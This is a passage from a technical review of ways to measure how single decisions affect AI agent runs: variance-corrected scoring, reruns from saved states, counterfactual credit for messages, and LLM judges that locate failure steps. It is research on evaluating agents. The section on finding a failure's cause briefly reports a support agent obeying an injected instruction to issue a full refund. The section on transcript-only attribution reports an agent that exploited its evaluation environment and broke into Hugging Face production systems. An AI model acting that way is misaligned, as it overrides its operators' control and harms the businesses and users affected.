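*AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) relaxes the rule slightly. It may fit its values to earlier games in the evaluation, but never to the game it is correcting. Each correction still averages zero, and the values improve as more games are played.

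They also deal with evaluators who check the results repeatedly and stop as soon as one player seems ahead. In their simulated leaderboard, an evaluator who did this with ordinary confidence intervals declared a false winner 61 percent of the time when the players were equal. They instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals wide enough to remain valid however often the evaluator checks.

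On 71,439 hands played by 15 set-ups of language-model agents, AIVAT reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. With intervals whose guarantee holds only approximately, for long matches, measuring a win rate to within one big blind per hand took a median of 74 times as many hands using raw winnings as using the corrected scores. With exact intervals, the median ratio was only 1.37, because their width also depends on the largest possible result, which the correction does not reduce.

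### From poker to language-model agents

Evaluators already use AIVAT for language models that play poker. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) rates models by their luck-adjusted winnings over 5,000 hands against a strong poker program. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that AIVAT reduces variance about 30-fold, so 5,000 hands are about as informative as 150,000 uncorrected ones. At $70 to $300 per thousand hands, playing 150,000 hands would cost $10,500 to $45,000 per model.

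The method works here partly because the evaluator controls the opponent. *PokerSkill* says the correction relies on knowing the opponent's strategy. The language model's own probabilities therefore don't need to be known, and its choices still count as decisions in the corrected score.

#### Unknown probabilities

Unlike card games, most agent tasks involve chance events whose probabilities are unknown, such as a website timing out or a search engine returning a useful page. Pan and Schölkopf note that this is the usual case, and that there are usually too many possible next situations to average over. They get around both problems by training a network to sort the environment's responses into a small set of codes that represent the chance events.

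They tested this on simplified Atari games by training agents with and without a term for chance effects. Agents trained with the term scored higher in games with random events, and the term made no difference in the others. This is good evidence that estimating chance effects helps in training, but they did not check whether the effects assigned to single events were accurate. Also, a tool's text output varies much more than the next frame of a simple game.

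Chance is easier to correct for in a simulated environment. When a game is too complicated to write out in full, White and Bowling suggest treating each call to the random number generator as a chance event. An evaluator who builds a simulated shop, for example, sets the probability that a delivery arrives late, so logging whether each delivery was drawn as late would be enough to correct for that chance.

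If the evaluator doesn't know the probabilities but can make the environment respond again from the same point, the average value of a few fresh responses can replace the exact average. The real response and the fresh ones come from the same distribution, so the difference between the real response's value and the fresh average still averages zero.

Events with unknown probabilities can stay in the score. The average remains correct, but luck from these events counts as part of the agent's performance.

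#### Estimated values

The values also have to come from somewhere, such as rerunning the agent or training a model to predict its score. Errors in them don't bias the average, but they can badly distort the account of a single run. Suppose the evaluator overestimates the agent's chance of success after the error message, at 0.9 instead of 0.7, and has the other values right. The expected value after a guess is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34, and the account of the run becomes:

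0.65 − 0.31 + 0.56 + 0 + 0.10 = 1

The careful fix now gets no credit, and the message gets too much. The effects still add up to the final score, but they would for any set of values, so the correct total is not evidence that the effects are right.

The poker results show that the method can rate a player with far fewer hands, but none of them tests whether its score for a particular decision is accurate.

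#### The model's own sampling

To correct for an agent's own choices, as AIVAT does, the evaluator needs the probability of each action just before the agent takes it. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, and many token sequences amount to the same action. An agent can begin a diagnosis in thousands of ways, for example, so the evaluator would have to estimate the 0.7 probability by sampling the agent repeatedly at that point and sorting its responses by action.

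The answer also depends on where the decision point is. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. An agent may have a 30 percent chance of guessing before it reasons, and close to a 100 percent chance once it has written that the cause is obvious. If the guess is scored after the reasoning, it has almost no effect relative to the agent's own policy, because the value already fell during the reasoning. It is simplest to treat the reasoning and the action that follows as one decision.

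In much software work, the same command on the same files gives nearly the same output each time, so chance has little effect. Most of the variation between repeated runs then comes from the model's sampling.

### Whether a lucky choice is skill

The identity credits the agent with +0.20 for the careful fix, even though the choice was partly a lucky draw from its own policy.

Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, argue that a player's own randomness can be luck. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks among the three moves at random with equal probability will win, lose and draw equally often against any opponent. A measure that counts only chance events would put the luck in this game at zero, because the game has no cards or dice.

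To measure how much chance events matter, Cloud and Laber split the variance of a game's result into two parts:

variance of the result = variance explained by the chance events + average variance that remains when the chance events are fixed

They applied this to 150,000 hands played against the poker program DeepStack, most of them by another program and the rest by 33 people. The cards typically explained between 0 and 2 percent of the variance in a player's winnings per hand.

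The remaining 98 percent of the variance in poker isn't all skill, because it includes the players' random choices and any effect of a card that depends on what the players did, such as a lucky card being worth more in a large pot. The estimate could also be too low, because it is the variance of a neural network's predictions, which stays small if the network has learned little.

The repair example shows how much the dependence on earlier choices can matter. By Cloud and Laber's measure, the error message explains 1.6 percent of the variance in the agent's score, because the measure averages over all the runs in which the agent diagnoses first and the message plays no part. The skill-and-luck identity gives a larger share. Each effect in it averages zero given everything that came before, so the average squared effects add up to the total variance:

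| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Opening (decision) | 23% |
| Error message after a guess (chance) | 5% |
| Careful or hasty fix after the message (decision) | 2% |
| Everything later | 70% |

The 23 percent for the opening comes entirely from the agent's own randomness. Given the same task and information, the agent sometimes diagnoses and sometimes guesses.

Scoring against a reference agent can separate this randomness from skill. One part of each decision effect compares the agent's policy with the reference agent's at that point, and the other compares the action taken with the agent's policy.

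| Decision | Agent's policy against reference | This action against agent's policy | Decision effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | +0.06 | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Careful fix | −0.10 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| **Total** | **−0.04** | **+0.06** | **+0.02** |

At the points this run reached, the agent's policy was slightly worse than the reference agent's (−0.04), and its random draws were slightly better than its own average (+0.06). Adding these to the starting value and the chance effects gives the final score: 0.48 − 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.50 = 1. Over many runs, the draws average zero and the policy column averages 0.17, which is the whole gap between the two agents. The policy column therefore measures skill relative to the reference agent, and the draws account for some of the differences between runs.

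A large difference in skill can be very hard to see in single runs. Cloud and Laber also propose measuring how much of the variance in results the players' skill ratings explain. If the two repair agents each do half of a set of runs, the choice of agent explains only 3 percent of the variance in scores, although their success rates differ by 17 percentage points.

A policy can be flawed even when a particular action was an unlucky draw from it. In poker, randomizing is part of playing well, so a bluff that fails may not be a mistake. The repair agent has no opponent to deceive, so it gains nothing by being unpredictable. Each guess is an unlucky draw, but the policy is flawed because it guesses 30 percent of the time. If the agent always diagnosed first, it would succeed 80 percent of the time instead of 65.

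## Rerunning from a decision to measure its effect

An evaluator can estimate the effects of a real agent's decisions by repeatedly returning the run to a decision point, taking a chosen action there, letting the agent finish, and counting how often it succeeds.

### The procedure

1. Save everything that could affect the rest of the run, including the transcript, the files, the running programs and the state of any service the agent uses.
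2. Restore this state just before the decision.
3. Repeat the original action, force a different one, or redraw it by letting the agent choose again.
4. Let the same agent continue to the end, and score the result.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times for each kind of action, and compare the success rates, with an interval for the difference.

For the repair run, an evaluator might go back to the opening, force the guess in 28 reruns and let the agent choose again in another 28. If 8 of the first group and 18 of the second succeed, the estimated effect of guessing is 8/28 − 18/28 = −0.36 (95 percent interval −0.60 to −0.11), compared with a true effect of −0.35.

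The original action needs reruns too, because the original result is only one sample. The original run guessed at a repair and scored 1, while diagnosing first succeeds 80 percent of the time. Comparing these two numbers makes guessing look better by 0.2, but guessing succeeds only 30 percent of the time, so it is worse by 0.5.

Failed runs cause the opposite error, because some would have succeeded on a second try without any correction. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether models can repair a failed run by changing one action. They started with 78 failures on tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three fresh attempts. They restarted each run at its first irreversible action and repeated what the agent had done. In 16 cases, at least two of five continuations succeeded. They dropped these cases and, for the rest, subtracted the success rate of such "placebo"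 reruns from the success rate after a repair.

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) tested whether splicing together existing logs could replace reruns, by switching models partway through software repair runs. Early switches changed the next action in 74 to 77 percent of cases, so the rest of the original log described situations that never arose. Gonuguntla also predicted the result of each switch from the second model's own log of the same task. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either it or the real result was a success. The models were small and solved at most 3 percent of the tasks, so there were few successes to predict.

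### How many reruns it takes

For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of reruns needed for each is about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level.

| Comparison | Success rates | Reruns per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing or diagnosing | 0.30 and 0.80 | 12 |
| Guessing or the agent's usual mix | 0.30 and 0.65 | 28 |
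| Careful fix or the agent's usual mix | 0.90 and 0.70 | 59 |
| Guessing or the usual mix, for the reference agent | 0.40 and 0.48 | 600 |
| A difference of 0.05 near 0.5 | 0.475 and 0.525 | 1,570 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many reruns. Measuring the size of an effect takes more reruns than detecting it. With 28 reruns per arm, the interval for the guess's effect was wide enough to include both small and very large values. Narrowing that interval to ±0.05 takes about 670 reruns per arm.

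Scoring every decision in a run takes far more reruns. The software repair runs that Bjarnason and colleagues logged had about 31 tool calls each. If the environment always responds in the same way, the success rate after one action is also the success rate before the next, so 31 sets of 28 reruns, or 868 in total, cover all 31 decisions. But 31 tests at the 5 percent level would produce one or two false alarms on average even if no decision mattered. Correcting for this raises the total to about 1,770. Finding effects of 0.05 would take nearly 49,000 reruns, even without the correction. Reruns that start late in a run are shorter, which reduces the computation by perhaps half.

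Restoring the saved state adds little time to a rerun. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that each restoration took 14.2 seconds when the files were copied back and the earlier actions repeated, about half a second with two existing sandbox systems, and 2 milliseconds with the paper's own system.

### When a rerun is valid

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, give an exact condition. The saved record must predict the rest of the run as well as the complete state would:

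P(rest of run, score | forced action, record) = P(rest of run, score | forced action, complete state)

They divide systems into three cases:

- **Recorded:** the record contains everything that affects what follows, and the evaluator restores all of it. The only error left is sampling error.
- **Resampled:** some part of the environment is random, and each rerun draws it again with the correct probabilities, given the record. The average is still correct, but the estimate is noisier.
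- **Hidden state:** something affects the rest of the run, and the evaluator neither restores it nor redraws it correctly. The estimate can then be wrong however many reruns there are.

Chen and colleagues put a system in the third case unless someone can show that it belongs in one of the first two.

Running programs are a common source of hidden state. If an evaluator restores only the files, a program that is still running may have file contents in memory that no longer exist on disk. *RippleCP* (2026), which measures the value of saving a coding agent's progress, restores files and the agent's history but not running programs.

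A random number generator can also be part of the hidden state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state five times and continued with a fixed script instead of a model. The five copies always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent. The saved state left out the generator's position in its sequence of random numbers. When they restored that position too, all 24 states matched the original run.

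The evaluator therefore has to compare at least one restored copy with the original run, not only with other copies. The final scores matched in every condition, so checking only scores would have missed the problem. Copies that share a random seed also face the same tool failures, at least until their actions differ. Running 28 of them would sample the agent's choices 28 times but the environment's random events only once. To measure an average effect, the evaluator should give each rerun a fresh seed.

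Pakhomov and Nijkamp want every replay study to report how closely its restored runs match the original, and they found no earlier method that did so in the form they propose. Some studies check part of this. Canale and Soulis repeat every recorded action and require each output to match byte for byte before they change anything. Gonuguntla rebuilt 708 states by repeating 11,702 commands, and every return code matched in 707 of those states. This check is weaker because a return code shows only whether a command succeeded.

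Even a perfect restoration holds constant facts that the agent did not know. In the variant of the repair example where the error message depends on the type of fault, every rerun has the same fault as the original run. The reruns would therefore measure the effect for that fault, −0.07, rather than the average effect, −0.35. To learn whether guessing is a bad habit, an evaluator has to run the comparison on many tasks.

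#### Tools with irreversible effects

Restoring an agent's files does not reverse a payment it has already sent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes how a rerun can cause a second payment. After the restoration, the agent words its request slightly differently, so the payment service treats it as new and pays again. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any way to roll back an agent's state.

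One solution is to record the service's original response and return it during the rerun instead of contacting the service again. This works only while the agent makes the same request. If the agent requests a smaller refund, for example, no recorded response exists and a simulated service has to supply one, so the measured effect depends on how accurate the simulation is.

#### Variation in the model's output

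Even at temperature zero, a hosted model's output can vary with the other requests on its server. In Gonuguntla's control reruns, which kept the same model and temperature, one model departed from its original actions 90 to 96 percent of the time and the other about half the time. Success rates can still be compared if both arms run under the same conditions, but a single rerun provides almost no evidence about a decision's effect.

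Most replay methods restore a model by having it process the earlier text again, which can leave slightly different numbers in its memory than it had when it generated the text. To test the effect of this, Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, estimated the effects of single tokens in solutions to math problems, first by resuming from the model's saved memory and then by reprocessing the text. In the main experiment, 34 percent of the estimates changed sign or moved to or from zero between the two methods, compared with 15 percent when Matteson resumed from the saved memory both times.

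The errors from re-reading averaged close to zero, so they have little effect on averages over many decisions, but they matter more when someone uses the estimates to pick out individual tokens. Both kinds of disagreement fell to exactly zero with software that makes the calculations independent of other requests. Evaluators who run their own models can use such software, but those who rely on a hosted model may not be able to.

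### Replacing one message in a team of agents

Chen and colleagues' own method is called C3, for credit assignment by counterfactual continuation. It scores messages in a team of agents that communicate only through text. At each decision point, one agent writes several alternative messages from the same context. The rest of the team then completes the task one or more times after each message. The credit for a message is

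average score after this message − average score after the other messages

Leaving the message out of its own baseline matters when there are few alternatives, because with only two, including it would halve every credit. If the condition on the record holds and the evaluator fixes the number of continuations beforehand, the expected credit equals the decision effect.

The noise follows a simple law:

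variance of a credit = σ² × n / (c × (n − 1))

- n = the number of alternative messages
- c = the number of continuations after each message
- σ² = the variance of the score once the message is fixed

The formula does not depend on the number of agents. Across six teams with 2 to 10 decision points, the observed variance was 0.90 to 1.07 times the predicted variance. For the opening of the repair example, σ² is about 0.2. With four alternatives and four continuations each, an estimate would have a standard deviation of 0.26, while the true effects are +0.15 and −0.35. A single estimate is too noisy to explain one run, though training can average over thousands of estimates.

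Chen and colleagues also measured split-half reliability for the first message in each team's run. They divided each message's four continuations into two pairs, ranked the messages using each pair, and calculated the correlation between the rankings.

| Team | Decision points | Reliability | Variance of true values | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 2 | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
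| Three agents | 3 | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 4 | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Four agents, two of them in parallel | 4 | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Five agents | 5 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Ten agents | 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

Reliability is lower for the ten-agent team mainly because its first message matters less. The first agent only restates the problem, so its possible messages have nearly the same value. Ranking them as reliably as the two-agent team's messages would take roughly 100 continuations per message in each half, instead of two. A later decision in the ten-agent team might be much easier to score.

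A further test compared C3 with a learned critic, a model trained to predict each message's score without running it. Both ranked four alternative messages at decision points that the critic had not seen in training, and their rankings were compared with a reference based on 16 fresh continuations per message. C3 used four continuations per message and had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, compared with 0.29 for the critic. Two independent sets of 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the highest agreement that could be expected. Training the critic on up to four times as much data did not close the gap in correlation. However, the critic used no continuations at the test points, so it takes much less compute to use.

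#### Results in training

Chen and colleagues also used the credits to train a two-agent team on math problems. With answers limited to 512 tokens, the team trained with C3 scored 82.8 percent on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The best competing method, which gives every decision in a run the same credit, scored 74.5 percent. The 8.28-point difference was consistent over five training runs. On the other three benchmarks, the differences ranged from 0.1 to 2.7 points and were not statistically significant.

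The gain on MATH500 nearly disappeared when answers could be up to 2,048 tokens long. C3 scored 89.5 percent, compared with 88.5 for the untrained model and 89.0 for the competing method before its training became unstable. Much of the gain in the first experiment may therefore have come from learning to fit solutions into 512 tokens. C3 used 37 percent fewer training tokens than a method with a learned critic, because it regenerates only the messages after each decision.

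The models had only 4 or 8 billion parameters, and the teams solved math problems without outside tools. The text therefore contained everything each agent read, so every experiment fell under the "recorded" case. The results support using C3 to estimate effects in that case, but they don't show how it would perform on a coding agent with hundreds of files and a live server.

#### Why deleting an agent measures something else

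A simpler test is to delete an agent's message and see how the score changes. This measures the value of having the agent there at all. If a team succeeds 65 percent of the time with its planner's usual messages, 60 percent with one particular plan and 50 percent without any plan, deletion credits that plan with a gain of 10 percentage points, even though it did 5 points worse than the planner's usual messages.

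Chen and colleagues prove that this gap does not shrink with more reruns. The gap is the same for every alternative message at one decision point, so it does not change how those messages rank, but it differs between decision points and can therefore distort comparisons between agents.

They measured the gap at 150 decision points in the three-agent team. Where the team's later answers depended most on the message and the alternatives differed in value, deletion changed the score by only 0.02 on average, but the average absolute change was 0.20, some of which is sampling noise. Deletion is the right test for whether to keep an agent in the team.

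### Finding the step that caused a failure

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issues the refund only carries out an earlier decision, so blaming it would be a mistake. Shah's tool can test such explanations with five interventions:

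- redraw the agent's action
- force a particular action
- replace the result of a tool call
- edit the history that the agent sees
- switch to another model for the rest of the run

Redrawing is the basic test because it requires no idea of what the agent should have done. But after redrawing an early step, the agent makes all its later choices again too, so a harmless step can look decisive. In a failed version of the repair run, the agent opens an irrelevant file, guesses a patch, gets no error message and never finds the fault. These are its chances of success if it chooses again from each point:

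| Rerun starts from | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Opening the file | 0.65 |
| Guessing the patch | 0.65 |
| The first step after the guess | 0.20 |

Choosing the file again seems to improve the result by 0.65 over the original failure, even though the choice of file made no difference. Shah's solution, the point-of-commitment rule, is to attribute the failure to the latest step where choosing again still improves the result by a statistically significant amount.

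The step that the rule selects can depend on the number of reruns. With ten reruns per step, it would usually select the guess, because two successes in ten are too few to rule out zero. With 100 reruns, about 20 would succeed from the step after the guess, and the rule would select that step or a later one. An evaluator can avoid this dependence by comparing the success rates just before and just after each event. Opening the file then has an effect of 0, the guess −0.35 and the missing message −0.10, as in the skill-and-luck identity.

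#### Failures that need two mistakes

Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong. Shah built an artificial case of this kind with a third step that has no effect. The published total implies that each of the two steps goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. The chance of failure then depends on which steps the evaluator keeps as they were in the failed run:

| Steps kept | Chance of failure |
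|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Either one | 0.30 |
| Both | 1 |

Keeping one mistake raises the chance of failure by 0.21 if the other step is redrawn, and by 0.70 if the other mistake is kept too. Attributing 0.70 to each step would give a total of 1.40, but the two mistakes together raise the chance by only 0.91. The Shapley value averages each step's effect over the two orders in which the mistakes can be added, so each step gets (0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps. Including the third step's value, which was close to zero, the estimates sum to 0.909, compared with the true total of 0.91.

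The number of combinations of kept and redrawn steps doubles with each added step. With 31 steps, there are more than 2 billion, so the program samples random orders instead. Using 100 orders and ten reruns per combination would still take about 32,000 reruns. Some combinations also make no sense, such as keeping an edit to a file that the agent never created in the rerun. Shapley values are therefore more practical for a few major decisions than for every step of a long run.

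Shah validated both methods only on small synthetic cases with a known cause. These tests show that the calculations work, but they don't measure how often the program finds the right step when a real agent fails. The demonstrations use simulated tools, and Shah does not cover real tools with side effects.

### Whether repeated measurements agree

An evaluator who doesn't know the true causes can at least measure the same effects twice. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang who wrote the surveys cited earlier) did this for 172 decisions by an agent in ALFWorld's simulated household. Each measurement compared the original action with four alternatives, using 16 continuations for each of the five actions. Measuring all 172 decisions twice took 27,520 continuations.

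The effects estimated in the two measurements had an ordinary correlation of 0.74 but a rank correlation of only 0.33. A few large effects can produce this pattern if most of the others are too close to zero to rank. In the second measurement, only 3 of the 172 effects had an interval that excluded zero. Rankings of decisions within a single run agreed better, with a median correlation of 0.60 in the 29 runs where it could be calculated. At this budget, replay seems able to find the occasional decision with a large effect, but not to rank all the decisions.

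Zhang also tried to turn 30 failed runs into successes by choosing the alternative action that succeeded most often. Reporting the success rate used to choose that action would exaggerate the gain. If four alternatives each have a true success rate of 30 percent and are each tested with 16 continuations, the highest measured rate will be about 42 percent on average. Zhang therefore chose the action using the first measurement and tested it with the second. At the step where the agent was least confident, the chosen action raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points over repeating the original one. Intervening there was 3.3 points better than at a randomly chosen step, but the interval ran from −2.1 to 13.3.

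### Tracing money or trying another action

An agent that runs a business leaves a financial record, but reruns may still be necessary. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shop where agents start with $80,000 and spend 30 days buying from suppliers and selling abroad. Each of 15 models ran the shop ten times. Average final net worth ranged from $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5 to $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 51 percent of the runs lost money. The best expert-designed strategy earned $436,195.

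Pan and colleagues trace each gain or loss through the shop's ledger to the actions that led to it. After tariffs rose, for example, Gemini 3.5 Flash included the new costs in its prices, paused sales to the United States, and later resumed them on terms that made the buyer pay the tariff. The ledger links these actions to an order that earned $2,136.48. MiniMax M2.5 left shipping and tariffs out of its minimum price and lost $34.15 on the linked order.

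These figures show where the money came from but not what each decision was worth. If another price would have earned $2,600 on the same order, choosing the actual price cost the shop about $460, although the ledger shows a profit. The order also depended on finding the supplier, buying the stock and answering the customer, and the ledger can't divide the profit among these actions.

Some of the most important effects never appear in a ledger. A permit application appears only as a fee, even though ten small sales without the permit would lead to $20,000 in fines. Qwen 3.7 Max never had more than 22 percent of its starting capital in use on average, and the ledger doesn't show the profits it might have earned with the rest.

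Measuring a decision's effect requires rerunning the task from just before that decision with a different choice. Business Arena supports this by saving the state of the market, the agent's files and the exact context the model would receive next. Pan and colleagues found that logs and files alone were not enough to restore that context.

So far, they have reported using this feature to search for better results, not to measure the effects of single decisions. In one experiment, they ran three continuations from each saved state, kept the best two states overall, and repeated this every five days. The final net worth was $108,878, compared with $93,111 when they selected every day and $93,268 for the best of six separate runs. They conclude that one day is too soon to judge a business decision. That is plausible, but they report only one search of each kind, and ordinary runs of the same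 model had a standard deviation of about $51,000.

With this much variation, causal tests would also need many reruns. Detecting a $10,000 effect from the first day would take about 700 reruns per arm with Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose results had a standard deviation of $66,641, and about 56 with GPT-5.5, whose standard deviation was $18,816. As a practical compromise, the evaluator can use the ledger to find orders with large gains or losses and rerun the decisions behind them. This would miss opportunities that the agent never took, so the evaluator should also rerun some of the days on which the agent did nothing.

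## Attributing from the transcript alone

Some runs can't be repeated, so nobody can send the agent back to a decision point and count how often it does the same thing again. One example is a 2026 security incident in which an agent running on OpenAI's models exploited flaws in the company's evaluation environment and then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) recount in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* that investigators went through more than 70,000 messages and files to work out what had happened, and that each pass turned up evidence the earlier ones had missed.

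With only the transcript, a person or a language model acting as judge has to identify the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The judge must decide whether a suspicious step was a mistake and whether the run would have succeeded without it. The second judgment requires predicting the results of reruns that an evaluator would otherwise carry out.

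The definition assumes a yes-or-no answer to whether a different decision would have saved the run, but chance makes that answer hard to give. When the repair agent guesses a patch and fails, diagnosing first would have saved the run four times out of five. Forty percent of its failures begin with a diagnosis, and the judge has to name a step in those too, even though some may contain no bad decision.

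### Who&When

The usual test of such judges is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, labeled each run with the responsible agent and the decisive step. Software assembled the agent teams in 126 of the runs. The other 58 runs are longer and come from systems that people designed. Several annotators read the logs separately, then settled their differences by discussion. According to Ma and colleagues' DoVer paper, which reexamined the data, the annotators were uncertain about 15 to 30 percent of cases and disagreed at first on about 20 percent.

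Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting a model to do the same job:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops when it finds what it considers the decisive mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model picks the half of the log that contains the mistake, then picks a half of that half, and so on.

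Zhang and colleagues report best accuracies of 53.5 percent for naming the agent and 14.2 percent for naming the step. These figures are averages across both kinds of system, with and without access to the task's correct answer. Reading the whole transcript at once worked best for naming the agent, while reading it step by step worked best for naming the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

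Part of the problem was the prompt. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the guidance that the human annotators had followed, GPT-4o's accuracy on the hand-designed systems rose from 6 to 24 percent, with the task's correct answer provided. Many wrong answers are also close to the right step. In a 2026 test with a newer model, GLM-5.2, the all-at-once prompt found the exact step in 17.9 percent of runs but came within one step of it in 46.7 percent. A judge that is off by one step may well have identified what went wrong, but an evaluator who restores a run one step too late leaves the mistake in place.

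### Results in late 2026

That newer test comes from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), whose own method reached 52.7 percent on the same 184 runs with the same model. DeFA makes about nine calls to the model per run. It first maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects before choosing which one to blame.

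In one run, a team of agents had to count the films that appear in two rankings. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12. Another compared the two lists at step 16 and overlooked the film *Demon Slayer*, and step 19 gave a total of five instead of six. DeFA picked step 16, which matches the label. When Deng and colleagues removed the links between steps from the final stage but kept the same list of suspect steps, accuracy fell from 52.7 to 40.2 percent. The links therefore help to choose between suspects as well as to find them.

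Accuracy depends heavily on what the judge can see. Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but omit much of what it read, such as its instructions and the exact context at each step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these omissions prevent developers from reliably attributing at least 21 percent of Who&When's failures. The paper's own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three agent systems, with full inputs and the means to repeat each run.

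| Benchmark | Judge and conditions | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | All at once, GLM-5.2 | 17.9% |
| Who&When | DeFA, GLM-5.2 | 52.7% |
| Who&When, runs of 33 to 130 steps | DeFA, GLM-5.2 | 17.2% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | All at once, GLM-5.2 | 69.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | DeFA, GLM-5.2 | 80.3% |
| TraceElephant | Judge with search tools; agents' outputs and right answer | 17% |
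| TraceElephant | Same judge; full inputs, no right answer | 26.1% |
| TraceElephant | Same judge; full inputs and right answer | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | Same judge with reruns; full inputs and right answer | 33.3% |

The TraceElephant judges used models from 2025 or earlier, so those rows are better evidence of how much information helps than of how good judges are now. Providing the missing inputs and system descriptions adds about 13 percentage points, and providing the right answer adds about 4. Reruns add only 3, but the judge used them to check candidates it had already picked from the log, which can't help if the true step isn't among them. DeFA's description lists the task and the log as inputs but not the right answer, which makes its 52.7 percent more impressive.

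Long runs remain hard to attribute, and even DeFA is wrong five times out of six on the longest Who&When logs. Early mistakes can also be harder to find than late ones. In Magentic-One, one of TraceElephant's three systems, the judge found 8 percent of the early mistakes and 52 percent of the late ones. A bad plan at the start may do no visible damage until much later, and by then the log is full of other errors.

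Using a stronger model does not clearly improve attribution. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested one attribution method with five recent models. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on the automatically assembled teams, at 51.6 percent. Kimi K3 came last on those teams but did best on the hand-designed systems, at 31.0 percent. The hand-designed set has only 58 runs, so the differences between models on it amount to a few cases.

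Raj and colleagues think judges fail on long logs because they settle on a plausible cause before they have read enough. They built a set of 50 failures, MegaRCA-Mix, with a median of 286,000 tokens per record. After the judge's first answer, they prompted it three more times to challenge that answer and look for evidence it hadn't read. With these prompts, Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score for classifying the first consequential mistake rose from 0.471 to 0.608. F1 penalizes both missed and false answers, and a perfect score is 1. Just asking it to reconsider raised the score only to 0.479, but GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.356 to 0.569 with either kind of prompt. On short logs, where there was little left to read, the extra rounds often turned right answers into wrong ones.

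#### Failures made to order

The highest scores in the table are on *Who&When Pro* (2026), whose 12,326 failures have known causes. Its creators replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserted a mistake and let the run continue. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they kept only the runs that then failed. The labels therefore come from an intervention instead of an annotator's opinion.

These runs are probably easier to judge, though. They average 7.5 steps by Raj and colleagues' count, and each contains a deliberately inserted mistake, which may look out of place in a run that was otherwise going well. The labels can also be wrong by chance. If a run would succeed only 80 percent of the time from the point of insertion, it would fail one time in five even after a harmless change, and with only a single continuation, that change would look decisive. Running several continuations with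 the change and several without it would catch most of these errors.

*AgenTracer* (2026) made training data for a judge with 8 billion parameters by replaying runs and inserting mistakes. On Who&When, the judge outscored much larger general models from 2025 by up to 18 percent, so the logs contained more evidence than those models used.

### How reliable the labels are

A score of 52.7 percent is how often the judge agreed with the annotators, who may be wrong. Ma and colleagues reviewed the 29 Who&When failures on tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning, and considered the label uncertain in 14 of them. Besides the runs with several attempts, there were five cases in which two agents shared the fault. In one, an agent told another to click on a control that didn't exist, and the second clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting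 the problem. In seven cases, the reviewers found no clear mistake at the labeled step.

| Model | 15 certain cases | 14 uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 7% |

GPT-5's scores amount to about 8 of 15 and 1 of 14. Uncertain cases are likely to be difficult, so this gap doesn't establish that the better model was often right and the label wrong. Ma and colleagues also found the problem while comparing the models' answers with the labels. If a disagreement made them examine a case more closely, the split would exaggerate the gap.

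Annotators still disagree when they have full logs. TraceElephant's annotators could see everything the agents saw, and their first independent labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They resolved the uncertain cases by discussion, but agreeing on a label doesn't show that it is correct.

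The two benchmarks also define the decisive step differently. Suppose one agent makes up a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Under Who&When's definition, the decisive step is the made-up fact, because it is the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Under TraceElephant's, it is the failed check, because the run could still recover until then. Both answers are useful, but a judge can give only one, so its score depends partly on whether it uses the benchmark's definition.

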